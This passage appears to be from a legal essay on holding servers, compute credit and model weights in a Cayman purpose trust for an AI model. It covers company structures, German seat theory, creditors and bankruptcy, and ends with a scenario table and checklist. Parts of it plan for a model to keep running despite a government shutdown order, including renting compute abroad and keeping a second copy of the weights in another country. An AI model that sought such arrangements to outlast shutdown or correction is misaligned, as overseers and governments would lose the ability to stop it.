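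The sole-trader rule would seriously harm the example trust, because the company's only shareholder is the trustee. A German court would treat the servers as the trustee's own business assets, so the trustee's creditors could attach them. The company's creditors could also pursue the trustee. ADVANT Beiten's *Brexit and its effects on dispute resolution* warns that shareholders of such companies can be personally liable, and that a creditor may be able to enforce an existing judgment against them without suing again.

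Besides keeping its directors in the Cayman Islands, the Cayman company could avoid the problem by owning the German servers through an Irish or Dutch company, or through an American one. Germany has to accept companies from other EU countries even if their managers work in Germany. Mondaq's *Recognition of US Corporations in Germany* reports that Germany's highest civil court has extended similar treatment to American companies. An Irish company is the better choice when the developer is American, because a Delaware company would give the developer's liquidator another target in the United States.

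### When a court looks past the company

A company protects the servers only if it is independent of the developer. The leading test of an orphan company's independence arose from the collapse of Enron, the American energy company. JP Morgan Chase had lent to Enron through Mahonia, a Jersey company that a charitable trust indirectly owned. Mahonia's directors were partners in a Jersey law firm. When Enron failed, Mahonia claimed under a letter of credit from the German bank WestLB, which refused to pay, alleging that Mahonia and Chase had conspired to disguise the deal.

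*Control of special purpose vehicles* (Chadwick, 2007), by an English appeal judge, explains why Mahonia remained independent even though it entered into transactions only when Chase proposed them. Its directors checked the risks, sometimes asked for changes and would have refused a deal they thought improper. In 2004 the London court ordered WestLB's syndicate to honour the US$165 million letter of credit, according to ICC (2004). Other authorities can still look at the whole arrangement. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described a circle of trades in which Enron passed price risk to Mahonia, Mahonia to Chase, and Chase back to Enron.

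For Chadwick, the crucial question is whether directors keep the power to say "No" and can be expected to use it. He advises against giving the sponsor shares or the power to appoint or remove directors, and recommends a quorum of at least two. He also wants the sponsor to send requests instead of instructions. Directors of a model's company should treat the model's wishes as requests too.

English courts rarely disregard a company altogether, but they may reach its assets by finding that it holds them on trust for someone else. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013), a divorce case, the UK Supreme Court declined to disregard a husband's companies. It still gave his wife several of their houses, because the companies held them on trust for the husband, who had provided the houses or the money for them. A liquidator could make the same argument about the servers if the developer paid the supplier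 directly. The trustee should therefore receive the gift first and use it to pay for shares in the company, which should then pay the supplier.

Holding assets through a properly run company also does not make a sham trust valid. Jersey's Royal Court examined a supposedly charitable trust whose only asset was a company worth about £20 million. According to Ogier, much of the company's value had come from a Mr Hanson's private investment vehicle. Channel Eye, a Channel Islands news site, reports that the court found nobody had ever intended to create a genuine charitable trust, and that the trust's real purpose was to shelter assets from British tax.

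### Tax and seizure

Tax authorities also consider where people actually run the company. Chadwick cites a 1960 British case about three subsidiaries in Kenya. Their constitutions gave control to local directors and prohibited board meetings in the United Kingdom. When the businesses did badly, the parent company's directors in London took over every important decision, and the local directors stood aside. The House of Lords held that the subsidiaries were resident in the United Kingdom for tax, even though control from London breached their constitutions.

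A Cayman company whose directors merely sign what a London team sends them could become taxable in Britain in the same way. If the directors always followed the model's output, a tax office might even try to argue that management took place wherever the model ran. Owning servers at a fixed location can also give a company a taxable presence there. A company that runs a model and earns nothing will have little profit to tax, but renting out spare capacity would change that.

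Holding the servers through a company does not protect them from the company's own creditors. If the company fails to pay its electricity bill in Frankfurt, the supplier can attach its servers. Companies that own aircraft limit this risk by contract. Their lenders agree to claim only against the aircraft and related security, and promise not to ask a court to wind up the company. Mourant notes that Cayman legislation requires the court to dismiss or adjourn a petition that breaks such a promise. A server company could ask its larger suppliers for similar terms, though an electricity company has less reason than an aircraft lender to agree.

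Using a separate company for each country also helps, because the German company's creditors then cannot take servers owned by the English company. A single Cayman "segregated portfolio company" can similarly separate its assets internally, and Appleby's *Hong Kong and Australian courts recognise principles of segregation in Cayman SPCs* reports that two foreign courts have recognised this separation. But a German judge would then have to accept an unfamiliar division within one legal person, which is close to the problem the company was meant to avoid.

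The company's home court can also intervene. Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Court Intervened in Dispute Over Trust Assets* reported in October 2026 that a Curaçao court had imposed temporary control measures on a local holding company once valued at about $260 million. The trust at the top of the structure was in Liechtenstein. Each company from a new country adds another court that can intervene, so the trustee should add such a company only for a definite reason, such as Germany's seat theory.

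An ownerless company does not escape sanctions either. In 2022 Ireland's central bank estimated that 17 Irish special purpose companies had direct links to people subject to the sanctions against Russia, according to Oireachtas (2022), a record of the Irish parliament.

### Other ways to hold the assets

A foundation owns its assets itself, so it has no trustee whose creditors could attach them. It can also pursue a purpose without shareholders, so it suits the scheme Stastny and colleagues proposed. Since 2017, Cayman law has allowed foundation companies that need no members.

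The main drawback of a foundation is again the seat theory. Niermann and Meyn (2025) discuss a decision in which Germany's highest tax court applied it to a Swiss foundation run from Germany and denied the foundation legal capacity. Unlike an unrecognised company, a foundation has no shareholder to take its place, so the developer's creditors could argue that the developer had never stopped owning the servers. A Liechtenstein foundation might do better, because Liechtenstein belongs to the European Economic Area, but the European rules protect businesses and may not cover a foundation that does not trade. A foundation run from its home country is a reasonable alternative to the trust, though it would still be sensible for it to hold foreign servers through a company.

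A **local trustee or *fiducie*** could hold the assets under an arrangement that local courts understand. In Quebec, the trustee could use a trust that needs neither an owner nor a beneficiary. Elsewhere the local form is often unsuitable. A French *fiducie* needs a beneficiary, and a German *Treuhand* only partially protects the assets from the fiduciary's creditors. Appointing a local trustee for the Cayman trust instead would not change the property law that applies to the servers, and it would expose the trustee to orders from local courts.

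A trustee that rents computing power owns no hardware for a bailiff to seize, and it can switch to a provider in another country when the contract ends. If the contract allows it, the trustee can also stop paying when a government shuts the service down. But it depends on a provider that may raise prices, refuse to renew or go bankrupt while holding a prepayment. Renting for many years will often cost more than buying. Renting is better suited to a model that needs computing power occasionally than to one that the trust has promised to run continuously.

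The trustee can leave the cash in the Cayman deposit for now, since it is already the best protected asset in the fund. The practical risks are that the bank could fail, export controls could make chips harder to buy later, and a bank balance might be less convincing to the model than computing time it can use now.

Some deeds let the trustee change the trust's governing law and the courts in charge of it. The deed of another Formosa trust, for the founders' descendants, contained such a power, but nobody had used it, according to the Privy Council's judgment in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022).

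Moving the trust makes sense if the Cayman Islands repeals its statute or the trustee becomes unreliable. It does little against a creditor in Frankfurt, because the servers stay where they are. A clause that automatically replaces the trustee in response to a hostile court order could also backfire, as the Andersons' duress clause did. A trustee must use even a wide power for a proper purpose. The Privy Council held that the trustee of the descendants' trust had failed to do so when it removed the whole family as beneficiaries and sent the fund, worth some US$560 million by the time of the litigation, to a purpose trust. A trustee that moves a model's trust should be able to show that the move serves the model rather than helping the developer avoid its debts.

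### The example trust under four events

The figures below are illustrations of how the rules apply to the $20 million fund, not forecasts. They are based on the assumption that every transfer was complete, the developer kept no power over the trust, and Cayman law governs it. In the direct version, the trustee owns everything itself. In the company version, the trustee keeps the $8 million in cash and owns a Cayman company, which holds $10 million of servers and the $2 million computing credit. The copy of the weights is still valued at zero.

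The four events are:

1. A German court rules that the trust has no effect in Germany.
2. After that ruling, creditors with a large judgment against the trustee over another client's business try to attach everything they can find.
3. The developer files for bankruptcy in the United States 18 months after funding the trust. It was already in financial trouble when it paid, but did not intend to defraud anyone.
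4. The German government orders the servers in Germany to be switched off.

"Out of reach" means the trust should keep the asset despite the event. "At risk" means the result depends on a later event or a disputed ruling. "Lost" means the trust loses the asset or can no longer use it.

| Event | How held | Out of reach | At risk | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. German ruling | Directly | $13m: the ruling has no effect on assets outside Germany | $7m: German law treats the trustee as an ordinary owner, whose creditors may come later | $0: the ruling does not itself transfer the servers |
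| 1. German ruling | Company | $20m: Germany accepts the company as owner of the servers | $0: the directors really run the company from the Cayman Islands | $0: no court looks past the company |
| 2. Trustee's creditors | Directly | $13m: Cayman, English and American courts do not treat the trust's assets as the trustee's own | $0: if the trust failed in England or the United States, the trustee would hold for the developer, so its creditors would gain nothing | $7m: the German court follows the earlier ruling and allows the attachment |
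| 2. Trustee's creditors | Company | $20m: the creditors can pursue only the shares, and Cayman law protects those | $0: Germany accepts the company as separate from the trustee | $0: the company has not guaranteed the trustee's debts |
| 3. Developer's bankruptcy | Directly | $8m: the Cayman statute requires intent to defraud, and the Cayman court does not enforce the American order | $10m: German and English courts may help the liquidator under rules that do not require intent | $2m: the provider is American and obeys an American court's order |
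| 3. Developer's bankruptcy | Company | $8m: the same Cayman rules protect the cash | $10m: the liquidator can pursue the company as a later recipient that gave the developer nothing | $2m: the American court has the same power over the provider |
| 4. Shutdown order | Directly | $13m: the order covers only machines in Germany | $0: no other government issues a similar order | $7m: the order lasts for the servers' useful life and forbids moving or selling them |
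| 4. Shutdown order | Company | $13m: the order covers only machines in Germany | $0: no other government issues a similar order | $7m: the order applies whoever owns the servers |

The company removes a $7 million risk in the first event, saves $7 million in the second, and makes no difference in the other two.

The figures for the developer's bankruptcy are the least certain. German insolvency law allows the recovery of gifts made in the four years before a bankruptcy filing, so the trustee would struggle to show that German law protects the transfer. If an English court has recognised the American case, the liquidator can use a rule covering gifts that an insolvent company made in the previous two years. The $10 million is "at risk" and not "lost" because both courts would first have to agree to help, and the trustee could argue that the model's cooperation was worth something. If the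 developer intended to defraud its creditors, the $8 million in the Cayman Islands would also be at risk.

The results of using a company also depend heavily on who runs it. If a German court found that its managers were in Frankfurt, it could treat the company as the trustee's own business. The first two events would then have the same results as under direct ownership.

On these figures, renting puts less of the trust's money at risk. If the trustee keeps the full $20 million in the Cayman Islands and spends $12 million of it on rented computing over three years, each monthly payment is about $333,000. A German shutdown order would then cost the trust at most one month's payment instead of $7 million, and the developer's liquidator would find almost no assets outside the Cayman Islands. The company is therefore most useful for hardware the trust has a particular reason to own, such as machines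 that must keep running even if no provider will renew a contract.

### Checklist

1. Before accepting the gift, check that the developer is solvent and faces no lawsuit that could ruin it.
2. Choose Cayman law in the deed, with a definite purpose, a fixed term and an enforcer who is independent of the developer.
3. Take the gift in cash, in the trustee's Cayman account.
4. Leave the money there until the model needs computing.
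5. Rent the computing if a contract will serve the purpose.
6. If the trust must own servers, check local tax, export licences and whether the host country will accept the company.
7. Set up a separate company for each country, with directors who make the decisions themselves and can refuse a request.
8. Have the company buy the servers in its own name, and ask large suppliers to limit their claims to that company's assets.
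9. Keep a second copy of the weights in another country, if the licence allows it.
10. If the trust has to move, move it before a dispute begins.
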